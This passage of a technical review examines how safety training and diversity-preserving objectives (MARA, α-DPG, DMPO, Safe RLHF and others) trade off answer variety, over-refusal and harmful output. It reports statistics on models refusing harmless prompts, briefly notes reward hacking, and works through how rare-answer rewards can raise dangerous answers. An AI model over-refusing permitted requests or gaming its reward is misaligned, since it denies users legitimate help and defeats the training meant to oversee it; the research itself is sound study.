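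The comparisons also gave the models few examples of thoughtful replies to sensitive questions. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two answers, so the models learned mainly what to avoid. The researchers wanted a model that explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the user out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator". They hoped to train one by having workers choose the best answer in future.

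Part of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness came from using small reward models. When Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight, accuracy on the helpfulness comparisons fell by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They think larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones.

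The data can be repaired by adding a small number of examples. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned reasoning models on 1,000 safe responses to harmful requests. On a 7-billion-parameter model, they compared training with and without an additional 100 harmless requests, each paired with an ordinary answer. The ranges in the table cover three ways of writing the reasoning in the safety examples.

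| Training | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 0.8% |
| Safety examples only | 1.3–2.0% | up to 54.7% |
| Safety examples and 100 harmless ones | 4.0–7.3% | 6.7–12.0% |

Without the harmless examples, the model could do well in training by refusing everything. Adding them reduced the number of harmless test prompts it refused from as many as 82 out of 150 to between 10 and 18. It also made the model modestly less safe, as successful attacks rose from two or three out of 150 to between six and eleven. The improvement may be smaller on other kinds of prompt, because the 100 training examples and the 150 test prompts all came from XSTest, the set of safe questions that sound dangerous.

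Two other results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that over-refusal is not a fixed consequence of making a model safer. When they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model to answer every harmful request with one stock refusal and no reasoning, attacks succeeded just as often as before training, yet refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.8% to 10.0%. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained on short written reasoning, the rate of successful attacks fell from 52.0% to 1.3%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 2.0% to 2.7%.

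Kim and Kim's experiment indicated that varying the wording of the refusal data also reduces over-refusal. Safe-completion training replaces some refusals with partial answers. These remedies suggest that removing dangerous answers doesn't necessarily remove harmless ones too.

### Rare text or text that looks harmful

The strict version of the single-mechanism claim is true only if safety training suppresses text because it is improbable. Dialect is a fairly good example of improbable text. African-American English made up only about 0.07% of the documents in the web collection that Welbl and colleagues used, and their original model already predicted it poorly.

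The results for ethnic groups don't fit the pattern of detoxification suppressing unusual text. Before detoxification, the model predicted text about Hispanic Americans best, with a loss of 3.46, compared with 3.68 for text about European Americans. Detoxification then increased loss most for text about Hispanic Americans, presumably because the classifier associated it with toxicity.

Over-refusal has the same pattern. Asking how to kill a frozen computer program is ordinary, and a model that refuses to answer is reacting to the word "kill". *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) found that guardrails often reject harmless content because it superficially resembles harmful content.

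Safety judges don't always treat improbable text as dangerous. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the text filters of image generators on prompts in several English dialects. One filter flagged too many harmless prompts in African American English, while OpenAI's moderation tool missed harmful ones because of the dialect. If the tool had treated unusual text as dangerous, it would have caught more of them.

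As a side experiment, Bai and colleagues built a safety filter that does reject text for being unusual. They averaged a language model's internal activity on ordinary requests for help, then scored each new request by its distance from that average. They gave the detector no examples of harmful requests, but its best version still scored a random harmful request higher than a random ordinary one about 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

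The detector is the most literal version of the single-mechanism claim, applied to requests instead of answers. It would also reject a harmless request that was strange enough, and the researchers mention flagging off-topic requests as a possible use. Its success shows that harmful requests were unusual compared with their helpfulness data, partly because of how they collected the two sets.

Giving detectors examples of harmful text helped far more than improving their ability to recognize unusual text. With ten harmful examples, a large model's detector improved from at most 85% to 94%. A model with 13 million parameters reached 86% with the same ten examples, slightly more than a model 4,000 times its size reached without any. Developers who have tens of thousands of harmful examples therefore have little reason to use rarity as a proxy for harm.

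The evidence that safety judges mistake harmless text for harmful text is good for dialect, minority topics and over-refusal, but weak for villains. The judges do suppress some harmless text, including some that is unusual, and a model trained on their verdicts can amplify the error. But the mistakes mostly occur on text that resembles harmful text, and better judges and a few harmless examples reduce them. Misclassification is therefore a plausible cause of blandness near sensitive subjects, but it doesn't explain well why models also repeat each other on harmless ones, such as by telling the same joke about coffee.

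## Objectives that keep good answers varied

To make ordinary answers more varied, researchers have changed the tuning objective's target distribution, the measure of distance to that distribution, the penalty for diverging from the reference model, or the examples and rewards. Their main experiments measure the quality and variety of answers, mostly in mathematics, code and creative writing, and do not count refusals or harmful answers.

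### Equal probability for every good answer

When all good answers earn the same reward, ordinary training preserves any imbalance between them in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues remove the imbalance with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which gives a good answer a larger reward the less likely it was:

$$\bar r(y) = \begin{cases} r(y) & \text{if } r(y) < \tau \\ r(z) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big] & \text{if } r(y) \ge \tau \end{cases}$$

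Here $\tau$ is a quality threshold and $z$ is one good answer that serves as an anchor. The method adds only a few lines to an ordinary reinforcement learning program:

1. Sample a batch of answers and score them.
2. Among the answers that score at least $\tau$, pick the one with the highest probability under the reference model. This is the anchor.
3. Give every answer that reached the threshold the anchor's reward plus a bonus, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how many times likelier the anchor is.
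4. Leave all other rewards alone and update the model as usual.

The bonus cancels the reference model's preference exactly. Under the tilted optimum, the weight of an answer above the threshold is

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\bar r(y)/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\, e^{r(z)/\beta}$$

The right-hand side is the same for every $y$, so all these answers end up equally likely. The table shows the result for the five-answer example, with a reward of 1 for each safe answer, a reward of 0 for the dangerous one, and $\beta = 0.05$.

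| | Reference | Filtered | Reward under MARA | Optimum under MARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ordinary) | 0.50 | 0.526 | 1.000 | 0.25 |
| B (ordinary) | 0.30 | 0.316 | 1.026 | 0.25 |
| C (unusual) | 0.10 | 0.105 | 1.080 | 0.25 |
| D (unusual) | 0.05 | 0.053 | 1.115 | 0.25 |
| E (dangerous) | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | almost 0 |

Unusual safe answers rise to 50% of the output, compared with 15.8% after filtering.

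But suppose the score measures only how helpful or well written an answer is, and E also gets a 1. MARA then gives all five answers a probability of 20%, so the dangerous answer becomes four times as common as in the reference model. Ordinary training with the same faulty score would leave it at 5%. If E had started at one in 10,000, its probability at the optimum would still be about 20%. Training would rarely sample E, and MARA can only raise the reward of answers in the batch, but whenever E appeared, it would get a larger bonus than any safe answer.

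MARA's bonus depends on how rare an answer is, whatever the reason. If the reference model has already had safety training, its dangerous answers may be rare because of that training, and using MARA with a score that ignores harm would tend to undo it.

The choice of threshold matters even when the score accounts for harm. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest a fixed threshold where the range of rewards is known, and otherwise an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch. A percentile always passes some answers, so if every sampled answer to a dangerous request is harmful, the least bad ones still count as good, and the rarest of those gets the largest bonus.

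In the experiment where a language model had to produce either 1 or 2, many runs with MARA produced both numbers about equally often and still learned the required format. GX-Chen and colleagues then trained a small chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, on requests from real users and tested it on creative prompts. The quality scores below come from a reward model not used in training.

| | Quality | Variety of wording | Distance in meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
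|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| Same algorithm without MARA | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.9 |
| MARA, reverse KL penalty | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe MARA as improving diversity with no loss of quality. The quality scores support the claim about quality, but the evidence on diversity is mixed. In the better version, the number of distinct kinds of answer rose from 3.9 to 4.6, a difference of about twice its standard error, but distance in meaning didn't recover at all.

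One possible reason is that MARA equalizes the probabilities of texts, not of ideas. If a model can write one plot in 1,000 good ways and another in 10, giving each text equal probability makes the first plot 100 times as common as the second. With the answers 1 and 2, each idea has only one text, so this problem doesn't arise.

### Dividing the reward by frequency

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, group texts by their outcome, such as the final answer to a problem. They want to stop the drift in which training reinforces whatever the model already samples most. Their remedy, *inverse probability scaling*, divides each reward by the current probability of the outcome $o$:

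$$\tilde r(o) = \frac{r(o)}{p(o)}$$

They analyse a simplified model that has one adjustable score $z_i$ for each outcome and turns the scores into probabilities. With scaled rewards, the scores change at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = r_i - p_i \sum_k r_k$$

The probabilities stop changing when $p_i = r_i / \sum_k r_k$. Each outcome's probability is then proportional to its reward, so outcomes with equal rewards are equally likely.

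In practice, the program estimates $p(o)$ by counting. Suppose that in a group of sixteen samples, A appears eight times, B five times, C twice and D once, all with a reward of 1. Dividing each reward by the outcome's frequency gives 2 for each A, 3.2 for each B, 8 for each C and 16 for the single D. The rewards for each outcome then total 16, however often the model sampled it. To avoid extreme rewards, the program treats any frequency below a floor as equal to the floor. With a floor of 0.2, each C and the single D get a reward of 5.

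Sinha and colleagues prove that collapse is inevitable when training has no penalty. They argue that it is inevitable under the usual objective whatever the regularization, but their equation for the drift has no penalty term. With a KL penalty, the optimum keeps the reference model's probability ratios between answers that have equal rewards.

The method was tested on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid solutions, by measuring what share of those solutions the trained model found.

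| Task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal diagrams that fit experimental data | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Block structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules that fit observed traits | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These are the largest gains in coverage of any method. The tasks suit the method well because a program can tell whether two solutions are the same. The results vary with the settings in no obvious pattern. On the causal task with a floor of 0.2, groups of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 samples recovered 17.6%, 42.0%, 43.9%, 25.6% and 42.2% of the solutions.

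Counting doesn't work for stories unless another program groups them first. If sixteen stories all differ in wording, each has a frequency of one in sixteen, so every reward grows by the same factor and the correction has no effect. The method also doesn't preserve variety within an outcome. In a grid world with two equally good destinations, the trained model visited both but used only a few of the possible routes to each. In mathematics, the equivalent would be a model that varies its final answers but reaches each one through only a few of the possible proofs.

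Sampling answers in proportion to reward can also leave bad answers with some probability. In the earlier example, the classifier scored A and B at 0.99, C and D at 0.94, and the dangerous E at 0.10. Proportional sampling would produce E 2.5% of the time, while reward tilting with a $\beta$ of 0.05 would nearly eliminate it. A pass-or-fail safety reward avoids this problem because an answer with zero reward gets zero probability. Sinha and colleagues warn that their method can preserve undesirable answers if the reward doesn't penalize them enough, and they recommend combining it with harmlessness constraints.

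### Between forward and reverse KL

Kruszewski and colleagues keep the filtered distribution as the target but change how training measures the distance to it. Their method, α-DPG, has a setting $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The distance approaches forward KL as $\alpha$ approaches 0 and reverse KL as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

For each problem, the program samples four answers and checks them. It uses the same samples to estimate $Z$, the share of the starting model's answers that would pass, which it needs to compute the filtered distribution $p_*$. Each answer then receives the reward

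$$\hat r(y) = \min\left(\left(\frac{p_*(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1,\; M\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the current model and $M$, set to 10, caps the reward. The program subtracts the average reward of the other answers to the problem and updates the model.

Suppose training on the five-answer prompt has raised A to 80%, above its target of 52.6%, and lowered D to 1%, below its target of 5.3%. The rewards are then:

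| | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (too rare) | 4.26 | 1.29 | 0.002 |
| A (too common) | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.0004 |
| E (fails the test) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At a setting of 0.999, the reward only separates passing answers from failing ones, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. At lower settings, it also makes good answers more common when they have become too rare.

In the Lean experiment, Kruszewski and colleagues started with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 after supervised fine-tuning and tested it on 200 unseen theorems. The table shows the chance of a valid proof on one attempt and the share of theorems proved at least once in 256 attempts.

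| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, strong KL penalty | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate on the first attempt by almost 15 points, but the model covered 11 fewer theorems than it had before training. With $\alpha$ at 0.25, it covered four more theorems than the starting model, and its first-attempt success rate rose by less than seven points.

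Its lead over reinforcement learning with a strong KL penalty is only three theorems, so a larger $\beta$ may provide much of the benefit. Small differences in the last column mean little, since coverage fell from 86.0% to 81.5% when $\alpha$ went from 0.96 to 0.97, then rose to 83.5% at 0.98.

The proofs were also more varied. Kruszewski and colleagues measured the entropy of the lemmas each model used. It corresponds to about 63 equally common lemmas for the starting model, 13 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 48 with $\alpha$ at 0.25.

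The same setting determines how strongly training resists failures. If a share $m$ of the model's answers pass the test, and $\pi_{\text{pass}}$ is the model's distribution over those answers alone, the distance splits into two parts:

$$D_\alpha(\pi, p_*) = \frac{1 - m^\alpha}{\alpha(1-\alpha)} + m^\alpha D_\alpha(\pi_{\text{pass}}, p_*)$$

The first part penalizes failing answers, and the second penalizes the wrong mix of passing ones. If 1% of answers are dangerous, the first penalty is about 0.01 when $\alpha$ is close to 0, 0.1 at 0.9 and 1.0 at 0.99. For comparison, the second penalty for the narrow distribution that gave A 89% of the probability is about 0.42 when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and 0.31 at 0.99.

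Near forward KL, the penalty for losing that much variety is 42 times the penalty for giving a dangerous answer 1% of the time. At 0.99, the objective penalizes the dangerous answers about three times as much as the lost variety. A model flexible enough to match the target could avoid both penalties, but a less flexible one would have to trade one against the other, which may be acceptable for failed proofs and unacceptable for dangerous instructions.

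### Matching rewards within a group

*Beyond Mode Collapse* proposes Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), which compares the answers in one sampled group with each other. The program computes a target share $p_i$ for each answer from its reward $r_i$, and the model's current share $q_i$ from the answer's average log probability per token, $\ell_i$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/T}}, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

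The temperature $T$ controls how much the target favours better answers. Training minimizes the usual reinforcement learning loss plus a weight times the average of $(p_i - q_i)^2$.

The main tests were ten kinds of optimization problem, such as finding a short route through a set of cities. The *quality ratio* compares a model's solution with one from a specialized program and is zero for invalid solutions. DMPO scored 43.9% on text problems, against 40.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning, and 43.1% on image problems, against 38.4%. Its average across six mathematics tests was 44.5%, up from 42.5%.

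*Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes the gains to preserved diversity, but the evidence for this is indirect. The scores measure how good the solutions were, not how much they differed, and DMPO's entropy during training was lower than that of ordinary reinforcement learning. The link to forward KL is also uncertain. DMPO uses squared error instead because forward KL can make training unstable. When the researchers replaced squared error with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, the score on the image problems was 38.6%, almost the same as without DMPO.

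Averaging per token also weakens the match. Two 300-token answers with average log probabilities of −0.3 and −0.5 get shares of 55% and 45%, although the first answer is about $10^{26}$ times as likely as the second.

The bigger problem for safety is that every answer has a target share above zero, including bad ones. In a group with three good answers and one bad one, rewards of 1 and 0 and a temperature of 1, the bad answer's target share is 11%. The reinforcement learning term lowers the bad answer's actual share, but the matching term pushes it back up whenever it falls below 11%. The temperature in this example is realistic, since the best temperatures in the experiments were between 0.8 and 1.2.

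### Splitting the KL penalty

The KL penalty combines two pressures. One keeps the model's answers likely under the reference model, and the other keeps the model's own distribution spread out. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give each its own weight:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] + \gamma\, H(\pi) - \beta\, H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\sum_y \pi(y) \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

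$H(\pi)$ is the model's entropy, and $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, the cross-entropy, is large when the model's answers are unlikely under the reference model. If $\gamma = \beta$, this is the ordinary objective. In general, the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\gamma}\; e^{r(y)/\gamma}$$

A larger $\gamma$ evens out the reference probabilities and reduces the effect of reward differences. In the example where A earned an extra 0.1 and $\beta$ was 0.05, unusual answers fell to 3.6% of the output. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.1 increases their share to 17.9%.

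The ratio $\gamma/\beta$ acts as a temperature on whole answers instead of single tokens. Slocum and colleagues asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor. At a token temperature of 1.4, one story broke down into stray names and fragments of code. Their method, with the ratio set to 2, produced readable stories about different doctors.

The method, Soft Preference Learning, also has a version that trains directly on preference pairs, as DPO does. Slocum and colleagues used this version to tune Mistral-7B-Instruct and compared it with DPO at various token temperatures. They plotted three measures of diversity against three of quality, and their method gave the better trade-off in all nine combinations. When they compared it with DPO using more careful sampling rules, such as top-p, it was the best method in six of the nine.

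On school mathematics problems that a similar model could rarely solve, it beat DPO by 10% after 128 attempts and matched DPO's 128-attempt result after 84. DPO did better on easy and medium problems, where the most likely method is usually right.

A large $\gamma$ lowers quality and would also lower safety. Suppose the four safe answers earn 1, E earns 0 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the value used in the experiments. At the optimum, E's share is 0.0002% under the ordinary objective, 0.08% at a ratio of 2 and 8% at a ratio of 11, the highest ratio that Slocum and colleagues tried. The 8% share is above E's 5% share in the reference model.

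Refusals are especially likely to lose probability because they are so uniform. For example, ordinary training might leave a model with one stock refusal at 99% and 100 different compliant answers at 0.01% each. A ratio of 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales. Before rescaling, the refusal has a weight of 0.995 and the compliant answers have a combined weight of 1, so the model complies about half the time. Training data with a wider range of refusals would reduce this effect.

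Slocum and colleagues trained on the published comparisons from Bai and colleagues, which cover both helpfulness and harmlessness. Their average reward on held-out prompts combines the two, so it can't show whether refusals weakened.

### A forward KL penalty

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, keep a single penalty but change its direction, using forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence to the starting model. They calculate the penalty from the starting model's own answers, an approach they compare to rehearsing old skills. In mathematics and database queries, this raised the chance of success both on the first attempt and over several attempts.

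However, according to *SAGE* (2026), removing the KL penalty or replacing reverse KL can widen the range of solutions, but often makes training unstable and leads to worse first attempts or to reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the task properly.

Rehearsal also preserves some of the answers that developers want to remove. With the forward penalty, a reward of 1 for safe answers and 0 for E, and a $\beta$ of 0.05, the optimal model still gives E 0.24% of the time. With the reverse penalty, it would almost never give E. A starting model that still gives dangerous answers is therefore a poor source of rehearsal samples unless someone filters them first.

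### Choosing rarer examples

A developer can also leave the DPO formula alone and choose different pairs for it. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, build each pair as follows:

1. The model writes a pool of answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Answers near the top of the score range form the chosen set, and those near the bottom the rejected set. A setting $\rho$ determines how wide each set is. If scores run from 0 to 1 and $\rho$ is 30%, the sets contain scores above 0.7 and below 0.3.
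3. The program takes the most unusual answer from the chosen set as the preferred answer, and the most common one from the rejected set as the rejected answer.

When $\rho$ is zero, this is ordinary DPO on the best and worst answers. The program can measure how unusual an answer is by its probability under the model, by how often its words appear in the pool, or by prompting another language model.

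In the first experiment, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated fictional people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. More than 10% of them were called Astrid. Lanchantin and colleagues generated 10,000 people with each model and calculated the share of names, cities and occupations that were distinct.

| Model | Different attributes, average | Output in the required format |
|---|---|---|
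| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| After DPO | 8.5% | 99.99% |
| After Diverse Preference Optimization | 54.1% | 99.8% |

The first row looks more varied than it should because the share includes only correctly formatted answers, and a smaller set of answers contains fewer repeats. The other two rows can be compared fairly, and the difference between them is large. All valid answers in this task had the same reward, so most pairs compared a rare valid person with a common valid one, while additional pairs taught the format.

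In the second experiment, models listed five words for a story with a given title. With $\rho$ at 30%, the lists contained 74.6% more distinct words than the DPO model's lists, and the quality score was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", sixteen lists from the DPO model contained 31 distinct words, compared with 58 for the other model, and "witness" appeared in eleven of the DPO model's lists.

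Much of this gain disappeared in full stories. When the original Llama model turned each list into a paragraph, the advantage in the number of different words shrank to 15%. With $\rho$ at 50%, the advantage reached 30%, but the quality score was about 7% below DPO's. Word counts also don't measure whether the plots differed.

On dangerous requests, the wider chosen set can train the model to comply even when the reward model scores refusals highest. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, refusals score 1.0 and one answer that cautiously complies scores 0.75. Ordinary DPO would use a refusal as the preferred answer. With $\rho$ at 30%, both kinds of answer enter the chosen set, and the program picks the compliant one because it is rarer. To prevent this, the developer would have to exclude unsafe answers from the chosen set or use ordinary DPO pairs for dangerous requests.

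### Rewarding difference directly

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) adds diversity to the reward itself. Its method, DARLING, scores how different each answer is from the others in its group, rescales that score to lie between 0 and 1, and multiplies it by the quality reward:

$$r_{\text{DARLING}}(y_i) = r(y_i) \times \text{Norm}\big(\text{Div}(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_n)\big)$$

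The paper multiplies quality by diversity because the two have different scales, so one could dominate the other in a sum. Multiplying also gives no reward to an answer with zero quality, however original it is. But a mediocre answer can still earn more than a good one if it is different enough. A good but familiar answer with a quality of 0.9 and a diversity of 0.2 gets a reward of 0.18, while a mediocre answer with a quality of 0.6 and a diversity of 0.9 gets 0.54.

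*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) rewards an answer for diversity only if its quality passes a threshold, set for each prompt according to how well the starting model did on it. Answers below the threshold still receive a quality reward, so the model can learn to improve. An answer's diversity score is its distance in meaning from the most similar other answer in the group. Duplicates therefore score zero, whereas an average distance would still reward two identical answers for being far from the rest.

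A model can exploit a diversity reward by giving answers that are off-topic, malformed, padded or different only on the surface, so the paper explicitly penalizes them. A model can also easily differ from a group of harmless answers by producing harmful content. Unless the quality score accounts for harm, a dangerous but otherwise well-written answer passes the quality gate and earns extra reward for being different.

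### What the methods cost

All of these methods give the developer a setting to choose and most add some work to training.

| Method | Main setting | Added work |
|---|---|---|
| MARA | Quality threshold | Reference probabilities, which a KL penalty already requires |
| Inverse probability scaling | Group size and frequency floor | Deciding which answers have the same outcome |
| α-DPG | α | Starting-model probabilities and an estimate of $Z$ |
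| DMPO | Temperature and weight of the matching term | Very little |
| Split KL penalty | Ratio of the two weights | A new training run for each ratio |
| Diverse Preference Optimization | Width of the chosen and rejected sets | A large scored pool for every prompt |
| Diversity rewards | How to score difference | Comparisons between the answers in each group |

Sampling takes more compute than any other part of Diverse Preference Optimization. The five-word experiment sampled 100 answers to each of 5,000 training prompts, so the reward model had to score 500,000 answers. The group-based methods and diversity rewards both reuse samples that reinforcement learning needs anyway. Diversity rewards also require comparing every pair of answers in a group, which means 120 comparisons for a group of sixteen.

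These objectives often reduce precision, but not always. The loss was clearest in the Lean results, where the setting with the best coverage scored eight points below ordinary reinforcement learning on the first attempt. MARA and DMPO, however, improved their quality scores. Whether lower precision matters depends on who checks the answers. A mathematician with a proof checker can discard 255 failed proofs and keep the one that works, but someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice usually sees only one answer.

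Repeating a dangerous request helps an attacker, who needs only one harmful answer. If a model gives one with probability $q$, the chance of at least one in 256 independent attempts is $1 - (1-q)^{256}$. With the 0.24% that remained under the forward penalty, that chance is 46%. A method that keeps rare solutions reachable within 256 attempts may also keep rare harmful answers reachable, so a test of these objectives should count both.

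## Objectives that treat safety as a separate requirement

Methods that reward rare good answers can also reward rare dangerous ones, unless the quality score accounts for harm. The simplest fix is to add a safety score to the helpfulness score. But with a sum, a harmful answer can still score well if it is helpful enough, and the safety score can affect how harmless answers rank against each other.

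Suppose full instructions for a weapon score 3 points for helpfulness and 0 for safety, while a refusal scores 1 for each. If the two scores are simply added, the instructions rank higher, with 3 points to the refusal's 2. Giving safety ten times the weight puts the refusal ahead, 11 to 3, but it also magnifies small differences between harmless answers. If the safety model scores a conventional poem at 0.99 and an odd one at 0.94, the weighted difference is half a point. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, that difference multiplies the ratio of the conventional poem's probability to the odd one's by $e^5$, or about 148, at the optimum.

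People also find a combined judgement harder to make. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) found that crowdworkers agreed 61.7% of the time when they gave one overall preference, compared with 69.0% when they judged helpfulness alone and 66.5% when they judged safety alone.

Reward models have similar difficulties. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on Bai and colleagues' comparisons, using the helpfulness data, the harmlessness data or both. The models trained only on harmlessness made the right choice for 98.7% of XSTest prompts that call for a refusal, but for only 5.8% of those that call for an answer. When at least one of the models trained on a single set judged a case correctly, the models trained on both sets also judged it correctly only about 60% of the time, on average. All of these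 models were versions of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and the conflict may be milder in larger models, as Bai and colleagues found.

### A limit on harm

The alternative is to maximize helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. A *cost model* $c(x,y)$ scores how harmful an answer is, separately from the reward, and the developer chooses the highest average cost to allow, $d$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

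The usual way to solve this kind of problem is to turn the limit into a price. The *Lagrangian* charges $\lambda$ for each unit of average cost above the limit:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, show that for a fixed $\lambda$ the best model is again a tilted version of the reference model:

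$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

They also prove that the average cost of this model never rises as $\lambda$ increases. A program can therefore find the right value of $\lambda$ by raising it when the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. If the model meets the limit without any penalty, $\lambda$ is zero.

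Dai and colleagues adjust the multiplier during training, after each update of the model:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, \big(\mathbb{E}[c] - d\big)$$

In their first round, $\lambda$ started at 1 and the step size $\alpha$ was 0.01. With those values, an average cost 5 units above or below the limit raises or lowers $\lambda$, respectively, by about 5% in one step.

The step size can affect results substantially. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) reports that, on a ranking task unrelated to safety, reducing the step size from 1 to 0.001 cut the score from 0.711 to 0.488. Adding a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian kept the score between 0.724 and 0.743 for step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1.

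For any fixed $\lambda$, the constrained objective is a weighted sum. Its advantage is that the developer can choose a meaningful limit and let training find the weight. But a separate cost protects variety among safe answers only if they all have the same cost. If the cost model gives two harmless answers −3.0 and −2.8, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 and a $\beta$ of 0.1 multiply the ratio of their probabilities by $e$, or about 2.7, in favour of the more cautious one.

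### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues at Peking University applied this method to Alpaca-7B, an early open assistant. Crowdworkers labelled an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violation and self-harm. They also ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers trained the reward model on the helpfulness rankings, and the cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model gives harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost.

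The team ran the process three times and wrote new adversarial prompts before the second and third rounds. The share of answers that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. Helpfulness also rose by 364 Elo points, a rating computed from head-to-head comparisons, in human evaluations.

In a separate comparison, Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very high weights reduced helpfulness, very low weights reduced harmlessness, and even weights of 1 and 2 did less well than the adjustable multiplier. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final $\lambda$ has the same optimum. The advantage therefore probably comes from adjusting the weight during training, or from the right weight lying between the values they tried. They measured helpfulness and harmlessness but not how varied the answers were.

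The original aim was for every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues constrained the average cost instead, because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every possible answer.

### Why an average limit is too weak

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* that a limit on average harm lets very safe answers offset unsafe ones. If a model's answers to two prompts have harm scores of −10 and 5, where a positive score means the answer is harmful, the average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though one answer is harmful. In one of their experiments, the model already met the average limit while nearly half of its answers were unsafe, and training with that limit did not make it any safer.

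The method replaces each cost with $\max(c, 0)$, so making a safe answer even safer doesn't improve its score. In each batch, the program trains on safe answers for helpfulness alone, and on unsafe ones for both helpfulness and lower cost. The penalty grows as long as unsafe answers appear, up to a maximum.

| Model and training | Safe answers, by cost model | Safe answers, by GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
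|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 44.0% | 23.7% | |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B, Peng and colleagues' method | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before | 41.6% | 22.0% | |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Peng and colleagues' method | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The first column of results is probably too favourable, because the cost model that scored the responses also guided the training of Peng and colleagues' models. The two columns aren't directly comparable, because GPT-4 judged a partly different set of prompts, but both favour the new method.

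The change should also help variety, though Peng and colleagues did not test this. With $\max(c, 0)$, the two harmless answers that had costs of −3.0 and −2.8 both get a cost of zero, so the safety term no longer affects the ratio of their probabilities. The term then works much like a pass-or-fail test, except that it still penalizes worse violations more.

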